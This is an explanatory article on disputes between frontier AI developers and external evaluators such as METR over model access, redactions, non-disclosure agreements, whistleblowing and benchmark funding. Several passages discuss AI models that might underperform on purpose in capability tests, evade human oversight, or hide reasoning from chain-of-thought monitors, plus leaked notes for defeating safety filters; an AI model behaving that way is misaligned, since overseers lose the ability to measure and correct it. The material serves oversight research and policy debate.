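# Conflicts between AI developers and external evaluators over access to and disclosure of sensitive information

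## What evaluators need to see and what developers keep secret

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable AI models. The industry calls these "frontier models" and the companies "frontier developers". Since 2023 some developers have let outside organisations, known as external evaluators, test their models and examine their safety practices. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs that a model might act against its developers' intentions. They usually work under a contract that sets what they may see, for how long, and what they may publish.

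These terms cause friction because the facts that show whether a model is dangerous are often useful to rivals or attackers. In autumn 2026 the friction became open conflict. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them said publicly that they believed the cause was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes that.

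### The parties

Most of the evaluators are small non-profits. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves). METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept them from employees of frontier developers. It doesn't charge for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which lists tests going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. Other evaluators include Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Transluce.

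In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one whose staff work inside the developer. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

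The British and American governments have their own testers, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute describes its task in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Tests by the two bodies before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes making such checks routine.

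The developer's employees also explain systems to evaluators and answer their questions. During the work for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR wanted to compare what employees believed with what the company had told it in writing. It had completed one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. An employee in that position owes the employer confidentiality and owes the evaluator a true picture, and these duties can conflict during a conversation.

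### What each kind of information is good for

In an account of two attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) sorted the material it holds into four classes by sensitivity. The ranking is a fair guide to what developers want to keep secret. Published results are the least sensitive, followed by unpublished work on public models. The third class covers outputs of unreleased models, hidden reasoning, and access to models without their usual safeguards. The most sensitive class covers architecture, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

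**Model access.** The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, screen its inputs and outputs. Evaluators who can test only that version learn how well the safeguards hold, but much less about what the model could do for someone who got around them. They therefore ask for a version without refusal training, or with the filters off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack, and that leaked notes on how to defeat the filters would help others get past them.

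A model's **chain of thought** is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. Reading it helps evaluators tell whether a model failed a task because it could not do it or because it refused or held back, and can expose dangerous reasoning that never reaches the final answer. Developers often hide the raw text from customers. One plausible commercial reason is that a rival could train its own model to imitate that text. Sato, a METR staff member, told readers who had asked that the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 included some longer extracts of this reasoning, and that none of the redactions changed METR's conclusions.

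Knowing what went into the training data helps an evaluator guess which dangerous skills a model may have picked up. Evaluators also need to know about training methods, because if a developer has penalised a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, their absence from its chain of thought is weak evidence that the model doesn't have them. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether its training had applied such pressure. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible, but when METR asked for details, it looked again and found that this might not have been true. Anthropic then revised parts of its own report. The harm from a leak would be mostly commercial, since a rival could copy methods of selecting data that took the developer a long time to work out.

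**Architecture**, the internal design of the model, can matter to safety testing. METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its models did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next. A design that allowed this might let a model reason at length without writing anything down, and its chain of thought would then be poor evidence of its reasoning. Evaluators can also learn about a model's design without receiving design documents. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities (how likely the model rates each possible next word) make test results more precise and can also be used to work out a model's size.

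**Security arrangements** include the thresholds that trigger filters, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the rules on which employees can access which systems. An evaluator needs these details to judge whether the company would catch a thief or a misbehaving agent, but they would be just as useful to a thief.

**Incident logs** record what has already gone wrong. In its review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, because a statement that nobody has found anything alarming is only as reliable as the search for problems. For serious incidents, The Decoder reports that METR also asks for complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour. A leaked log might show outsiders a method of attack that worked, or it might embarrass the company. Outsiders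 can't tell which of these concerns led a company to withhold a log.

A leak of **customer data** harms the customers rather than the developer or the evaluator. Anthropic's 2025 case for the safety of its models relied partly on how they had behaved in real use. To check this evidence directly, an evaluator might have to read customers' conversations, which can contain business plans or medical details. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to hand over, though the evaluator would then have to trust the summary.

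**Legal advice** is rarely relevant to what a model can do, but it may show what a company believed about a danger and when. Under American law, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider risks losing the privilege that keeps the advice out of court. An evaluator's promise of confidentiality does not reliably remove that risk, so a company's lawyers have reason to refuse access even to an evaluator they trust.

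### One number that is both evidence and secret

In Anthropic's 2025 risk report, the same figure was both evidence and a secret. A risk report is a developer's written case about the dangers its models pose. This one covered the risk of sabotage, meaning the chance that the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, partly because people already had experience with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Much of that experience carried over if Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable.

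How would anyone show that the step was small? One way is to compare the computation that went into each model. Raw computation is a poor measure, because methods improve and a developer gets more out of the same chips each year. Anthropic therefore estimated "effective compute", the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. Roughly,

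effective compute = actual compute × gain in efficiency.

Suppose a developer uses three times as much computation as before and its methods have become twice as efficient. Its effective compute has then risen sixfold. The evaluator can compare that increase with earlier ones between models and ask whether increases of this size have brought surprises.

If a rival can guess the actual computation, say from the developer's chip purchases, it can use the same figure to work out the gain in efficiency. Dividing six by three shows that the developer's methods have become twice as efficient. If the rival instead has a good idea of the efficiency, it can work out the size of the training run.

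Capability tests also measure how much one model improves on the last, and METR had run its own on several Claude models. But a model might hold back and score below its real ability. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to serve a misaligned model's goals, and METR disagreed. A compute figure is valuable as a second source of evidence because it comes from the company's records and does not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

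Anthropic gave METR the estimate and, when asked, some of the method behind it. METR could not directly verify the figures, so it had to take them partly on trust. It recommended that the public report at least summarise what Anthropic had removed, and the final version disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase, along with some detail on how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed. METR thought it was appropriate to withhold the estimates themselves from the public report, and said these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment of the report's claims.

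### Four different limits

People who complain that a developer "censored" an evaluation may mean that it limited the evaluators' access, limited the evaluation's scope, redacted the report or required its approval before publication. These restrictions work differently and show up differently in the published report.

Access covers what the evaluator may see and use, including time and interviews with staff. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo, OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview, and it may withhold information on security or intellectual-property grounds, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"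 doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Scope is the set of questions the evaluator may try to answer. An evaluator can have excellent access and still not be free to ask the questions it thinks matter most. When OpenAI agreed to an assessment by METR that same month, it noted that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Readers can easily miss limits on scope because unasked questions leave no visible gap in a report.

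Redaction removes passages from a published report, and its effect depends heavily on whether the evaluator may tell readers about it. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. METR opens some reports with a redaction summary statement, in which it tells readers whether anything important to its conclusions is missing without a note in the text. Evidence can also stay private without redaction if the evaluator never includes it in the report. For an updated review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

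Publication approval is the right to block a report entirely. It can be hard to distinguish from redaction. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing confidential information without consent, and if it defines "confidential" broadly enough, the evaluator needs the developer's consent to publish almost anything. Anthropic checked METR's 2025 review before publication under an NDA and changed nothing. METR understood that the check was meant to catch leaks and gave Anthropic no say over the conclusions, but it described that understanding as informal.

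METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information. Each could also leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved any of that information for publication. This option gave each company something close to a veto over findings about itself.

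### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

Developers have good reason to worry about evaluators who work with several companies. Even an honest evaluator who has seen how one company solved a problem may reveal the solution at the next just by asking a well-aimed question. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared such leaks, and that the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Such a bar could limit a benefit that Brundage and colleagues attribute to outside auditors, who see several companies and can therefore notice patterns and spread good practice. Staff may also speak less freely to evaluators when a colleague is watching.

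METR's own security incidents support developers' concern that attackers could steal secrets shared with evaluators. In March 2026 someone stole a METR key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May hackers ran a sustained campaign against METR and may have been seeking access to frontier models. During the same period METR had accidentally exposed a database that held some sensitive model outputs, though it found no evidence that the attackers reached them. These incidents happened even though METR took security seriously, and a developer that shares secrets depends on the security of every organisation that holds a copy.

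Some information is dangerous no matter who publishes it. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, warns that reports on AI and biological weapons could draw attention to methods of misuse and so increase the risk they are meant to measure. Governments and companies have accepted the general point. In the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*). They also promised to share what they could not publish with trusted parties such as their home governments.

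Evaluators argue for access first because the company that wants to release a model on time also decides whether it is safe enough to release. Even a company acting in good faith makes mistakes, as Anthropic did over its training methods. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders who see only what a company publishes cannot tell whether it softened or withheld bad results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance hosted by the Canadian industry ministry, also supports openness by default on scientific grounds, since other evaluators need enough detail to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it.

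Evaluators can also point out that companies in other industries routinely show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers. Charnock and colleagues list tools that could also be used in AI evaluations, such as reading rooms on the developer's premises, accounts that expire, and interfaces that let an evaluator probe a model without holding a copy. METR already takes some precautions of this kind. METR (2026) explained that under its confidentiality rules, only the researchers on a given evaluation may see an unreleased model's output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename even among themselves. The comparison with accountancy is weaker in one respect, because financial auditors work to common standards and have a body that inspects their work, while AI had no such body when Brundage and colleagues proposed one.

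The developers' arguments are strongest against publishing technical details and against letting copies leave their premises. The arguments are weaker against letting evaluators read the same material on site, although the worry about what researchers will remember remains. They do not justify suppressing an unwelcome conclusion that reveals no secret.

### Who needs whom

Outside scrutiny can help developers catch faults before they cause expensive incidents, and it reassures customers. But the developer picks the evaluator, and under a voluntary arrangement it can decline to invite that evaluator again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Even METR, which takes no fees from developers, depends on them for access to unreleased models.

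METR acknowledged with unusual frankness in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good working relationships had shaped both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good editing, but readers cannot check which of the omitted claims were weak. METR's confidentiality rules also bar its staff from using non-public information to comment on a developer.

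The public has to rely on what is published. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) observed that people knew about that summer's hacking incidents at AI companies only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will limit that discretion. Starting in January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

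## 2023 and 2024: informal tests under non-disclosure agreements

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit. In early 2023 OpenAI let the team test versions of GPT-4 before release, and Anthropic let it test Claude. The arrangements were informal, and METR later made an effort to explain how limited they had been.

### The GPT-4 and Claude pilots

The team tested whether a model could acquire resources by itself and evade human oversight. Because a language model only produces text, the researchers let the models write and run code, and they supervised any step that could do harm. For a fuller study, they built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks. The easier tasks included finding a piece of information in a computer's files, and the harder ones included carrying out a complete phishing attack, which required researching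 the target and building a fake website.

ARC Evals, now METR, published its first findings in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) on 17 March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. Neither model could plan and carry out the dangerous activities by itself. Both could do some of the parts, such as browsing the internet, getting people to do things for them and making long-term plans, but not reliably. Beth Barnes, who led the team, and her colleagues called the testing "insufficient for many reasons".

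OpenAI gave some of the reasons in the document on risks that it published with GPT-4. ARC Evals had tested several early versions but not the final one, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. The team also could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples of a particular task. This matters because a model that fails at phishing might succeed after fine-tuning, and someone who stole the model could fine-tune it. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the risk.

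METR later said that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It did all of the work under NDA, with neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the decision to release a model, and METR's access was too limited for a proper evaluation.

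If METR had found something alarming, it could have told the company, but the public might have heard nothing. People who took METR for an auditor could have mistaken its silence for good news. Barnes explained in a later discussion that METR wanted to dispel the belief that it oversaw all the leading companies and would speak up if something were badly wrong. METR's own wording may have encouraged this belief, since in March 2023 the team had described itself as a third-party evaluator working in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic.

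The NDAs did not prevent all publication, as the March statement shows. But METR said it wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access and did not yet have them. The pilots did not settle who would decide whether unwelcome results from future evaluations could be published.

### The argument over whether companies used evaluators

*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2024) argued that METR did not regularly see new models before release, although many people in AI safety believed it did. METR had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since then. Stein-Perlman could find only one recent case of a company giving an evaluator access before release. Google DeepMind had apparently let the British government's institute test its Gemini models, but with their safety training in place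 and without fine-tuning. Google did let the outside groups testing Gemini 1.5 Pro turn its safety filters down or off.

OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that it would say more about independent audits later that year. As far as Stein-Perlman could tell, it never did, apart from mentioning METR's work on GPT-4.

Stein-Perlman thought that companies' external "red-teaming", in which invited experts try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, was no substitute for testing by external evaluators. Red-teaming typically involved several specialists, such as biologists, for about ten hours each. An evaluator brought a team skilled at drawing out a model's abilities, and tests that it might have spent 10,000 hours developing. These figures are rough, but the two kinds of testing do differ, because an expert in biology may not know how to get the best performance out of a language model.

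It was unclear why companies had done so little. Anthropic had said that working with METR required "significant science and engineering support on our end", without explaining why. Stein-Perlman could see why deep access might be hard to provide, but not why it should be hard to let an evaluator use a model over the internet, much as customers would, or use a version without filters.

Someone who had worked on the collaboration gave a more mundane explanation. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models, so keeping one running for the evaluators, with proper access controls, was a constant nuisance. Both organisations were growing fast and kept changing the people responsible for the project. On this account the difficulty was temporary, and sharing a model would take the press of a button once the arrangements were in place. The same person suggested a rule that if at least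 ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to as well.

Fear of leaks was a more lasting obstacle. Stein-Perlman's list of things that could leak included release dates, new features, a model's abilities and demonstrations of a model misbehaving, though such demonstrations would embarrass a company more than they would help a rival.

Some people inside the companies doubted that outside evaluators were good enough. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post recalled an employee at one of the companies saying that outsiders were very slow and that "we are just far better at eliciting capabilities from our models". That is believable, since employees had much more access, but the case for evaluators rests on their independence as well as their skill. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, made the point more sympathetically, calling for respected outside organisations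 that could judge developers competently.

Barnes conceded that METR was short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough tests of every leading company's models at short notice. But she thought METR was limited more by companies' willingness to share access and information, especially for work that would take METR little time. One example she gave was embedding a METR employee in a company to observe its processes, which is close to what developers agreed to in 2026. An employee of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, also wrote that SecureBio would like to evaluate models before release.

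Outsiders could not tell how much each explanation mattered, because the evidence was in private dealings between companies and evaluators. Basic facts were also hard to establish. Stein-Perlman's post at first left out the testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro and had to be corrected. Newspapers and the British government reported that companies had promised the British institute access to their models before release, but Stein-Perlman suspected that no such promise existed, and the companies had not cleared this up.

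### A safe harbour for researchers without an invitation

Most people who test AI models have no NDA or other special agreement with the developer. They open an ordinary account and see what they can make the public model do. They are still bound by the terms of service, and in March 2024, 23 researchers argued that these terms discouraged honest safety work.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers looking for a model's flaws often have to do what the company's terms forbid, such as trying to prompt a model to break its safety rules. The company could then close their accounts or sue them. The group knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. In one case the paper described in detail, an artist who showed that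 Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material lost one account after another, without warning or explanation, along with hundreds of dollars in fees.

Under the legal part of their proposal, companies would promise not to sue researchers who worked in good faith and followed accepted rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical part, companies would stop suspending such researchers' accounts, perhaps by letting universities or non-profits vouch for them or by providing a proper appeal. More than 100 people had signed an accompanying open letter when it came out, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024).

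Some companies already had safe harbours for traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. But Meta and Anthropic reserved the "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. The group thought this defeated the purpose of a safe harbour, since the company would be judging a researcher whose findings had just embarrassed it.

Criminals might claim to be researchers. For lawsuits, Longpre and colleagues had a good answer. A court could look at what the person had done, and someone who broke the reporting rules would lose the protection. Deciding whether to block an account is harder, because the company has to act quickly when someone asks for instructions for a weapon and can't wait to see whether a responsible report follows. The researchers admitted that telling researchers from criminals was the main difficulty, though they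 thought it was solvable.

Their evidence came largely from informal conversations among people already doing this work, so it could not show how many others the terms had discouraged. But it suggested that fear influenced what researchers published as well as what they tested. Some shared findings only with close contacts because they did not know what a company would tolerate.

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. The limits of the new protection remained unclear, and the proposal left each company free to decide whether to offer any. A safe harbour also would not have helped researchers examine unreleased models, because they still needed an invitation to do so.

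### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Employees could see much more than any evaluator. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The researchers were Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

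Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The previous year he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a human mind can. He sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides remained, but it did not work for outsiders. He said that sharing safety ideas in this way was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time.

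When Aschenbrenner pressed OpenAI to say what had been confidential, it cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked about such dates in public. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also noted that the planning timeline was public.

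That reply is strong on the dates but incomplete. OpenAI had publicly set itself the goal of solving the main problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. Outsiders could still have learned something new from an internal remark about when the company expected AGI and how it was or was not preparing. It is hard to judge how much, because the public knows the document only through Aschenbrenner's description.

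He also believed the leak was not the only reason for his dismissal. Earlier he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and methods. After what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Managers were angry, and OpenAI gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him this warning was why it was firing him over the document rather than warning him again.

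By his account, a company lawyer had also asked him about his views on AGI, whether the government should be involved in it, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return after the board removed Altman in November 2023. OpenAI also said that he had been unforthcoming during the investigation, because at first he could not remember who had received the document, and it objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders.

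OpenAI denied that the memo led to his departure. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation" (reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). She also said that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work. CryptoSlate quoted a longer version of her statement, in which she said that OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined.

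The two sides may have meant different incidents. The Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that Aschenbrenner had alluded to this breach on the podcast. But he told Patel that the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo, so he must already have been working at OpenAI. According to a footnote now in the interview, an item previously linked there was not the incident he meant. If OpenAI was answering a question about the 2023 hack, its statement about timing does not contradict him.

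Both sides may also have described the dismissal accurately as they saw it. OpenAI could regard the document as the cause and the earlier warning as a reason for a heavier penalty. Aschenbrenner would still be right that he would have kept his job if he hadn't gone to the board.

OpenAI's strongest argument is that a company can't let each employee decide alone which of its plans are confidential. Even a careful employee may not know what a rival could infer from a single line. In his defense, Aschenbrenner followed the ordinary practice of his workplace, used his company account and didn't try to hide what he sent. If managers tolerate a practice for months and then dismiss one person for it, particularly a critic, other employees will reasonably wonder what the real rule is. Aschenbrenner accepted that he had been undiplomatic at times and that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him. He later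 published a widely read essay on the future of AI and built a hedge fund around its argument, Fortune (2025) reported.

No independent party ruled on whether the document was confidential or whether he lost his job because of the memo. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 raised very similar questions.

### The price of leaving OpenAI

Aschenbrenner also turned down nearly a million dollars in OpenAI equity because he would have had to sign an NDA to get it. His case was slightly unusual because he left just before the equity vested, whereas the company's terms put other departing employees' vested equity at risk.

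In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed those terms in Vox. Former employees had to promise not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the company shares they had earned through their work, which for some was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the arrival of AGI, refused so that he could speak freely. Quartz reported that he lost his equity as a result.

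Vox obtained documents showing that OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. It gave some only a week, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI backed down within days, telling former employees in a memo of 23 May that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. A spokesperson said the company would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", NBC Los Angeles reported. OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement promises unless it had also agreed not to criticise them.

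That exception could matter a good deal, because senior people are the most likely both to have negotiated mutual terms and to know something the public would want to hear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees rather than all of them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the same period, pointed out how few people had publicly confirmed that they were free to speak. Former employees also still depended on OpenAI's goodwill to sell their shares. OpenAI was a private company, so they could sell only when it organised a sale, and its promise not to take away vested equity did not guarantee that they could take part.

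How much Altman had known remained in dispute. He apologised and said that he had not been aware of the provision but should have been. Vox, however, published an April 2023 document with his signature that gave the company sweeping powers over former employees' equity. The signature does not prove that he knew, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause. Fortune (2025) reported that in an April 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of having lied to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices.

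### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

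The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because governments did not yet oversee them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, in their view, since it mostly covers reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

- A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
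- It would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It would support open criticism, and let employees take concerns about risk to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

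The last principle went furthest, as the signatories wanted employees to remain free to go to the public until their company created an adequate anonymous channel. They accepted that people should use such a channel first where one existed, and should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily.

A developer could fairly object that this left individual employees to decide whether the channel was adequate, whether it had failed, and whether a warning required the confidential details. An employee who got this wrong might irreversibly expose those details to a rival or an attacker. The signatories answered that companies could avoid most of this risk by building a channel that people trusted. That is reasonable, but they did not say who would judge whether a company had done so.

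They also did not say which independent organisations they meant. An evaluator such as METR might have qualified, which would have given employees a recognised way to report problems to evaluators. But it might already have been bound by an NDA with the company. Later whistleblower laws addressed some of these questions.

Companies were free to ignore the letter's request. Around the same time, other OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged employees from reporting problems to the authorities. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported on their letter of 1 July. A month later Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive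 terms, how many employees had asked the company for permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether it had let them.

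## 2025 to spring 2026: published reviews with declared redactions

Evaluators had also signed restrictive contracts, and some of their terms became public in 2025. One contract barred an evaluator from naming the company that had paid for its test. Others let OpenAI decide whether an evaluation of its own model was published. By spring 2026 METR had developed a different arrangement, mainly with Anthropic. The developer still removed passages from its own report, but METR read those passages first and told the public whether it thought the removals were justified.

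### FrontierMath and its funder

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it, and Epoch kept nearly all the problems unpublished. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3. The Decoder reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%. That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, which was Epoch's first public mention of OpenAI's involvement.

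A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, set out the complaint in January 2025. The mathematicians had signed NDAs covering the problems, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or use common online editors. According to the post, most of them assumed that only Epoch would run the test and that no AI company would see the answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Under the agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's role. Epoch requested it before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

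The contract only partly explains why Epoch didn't disclose OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing both who was paying and that OpenAI had access to the data. Epoch AI later added that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two statements are compatible if Epoch could mention a company but not name OpenAI. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians about the funding, without naming the source. When it announced the partnership in December, it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

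Some readers wondered whether OpenAI's access had inflated o3's score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. One commenter urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, but a mathematician who had contributed to the test doubted that this would help much, since nobody could easily check whether OpenAI had kept its word. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running dozens of experimental models on the problems to see which design changes work.

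The 50 problems with hidden solutions would have allowed an independent check, but Epoch hadn't finished them. Its lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

The agreement left Epoch free to test any model on the problems and publish the scores. The harm was that mathematicians agreed to help, and readers interpreted the results, without knowing who had funded the test or being able to notice that this information was missing. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, now tells readers that OpenAI funded the test and that its models are among those tested.

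### OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports

OpenAI's contract with METR affected the findings more directly. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and published a report with a "note on independence". It attached a similar note to its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, saying that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

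METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but would not try to approve the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still supported the arrangement because it wanted to try out methods without "the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship".

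OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists METR's GPT-5 report among the work OpenAI reviewed before publication. OpenAI said it reviews and approves such reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is slightly broader than METR's description. Checking facts catches mistakes, but it also lets a developer argue about how an evaluator should describe an awkward result. There is no sign that OpenAI did so here. Sato, the METR staff member who listed the redactions, named two besides the extracts of the model's reasoning: details of a questionnaire OpenAI had answered, and some context about an interim report METR sent to OpenAI on 1 August.

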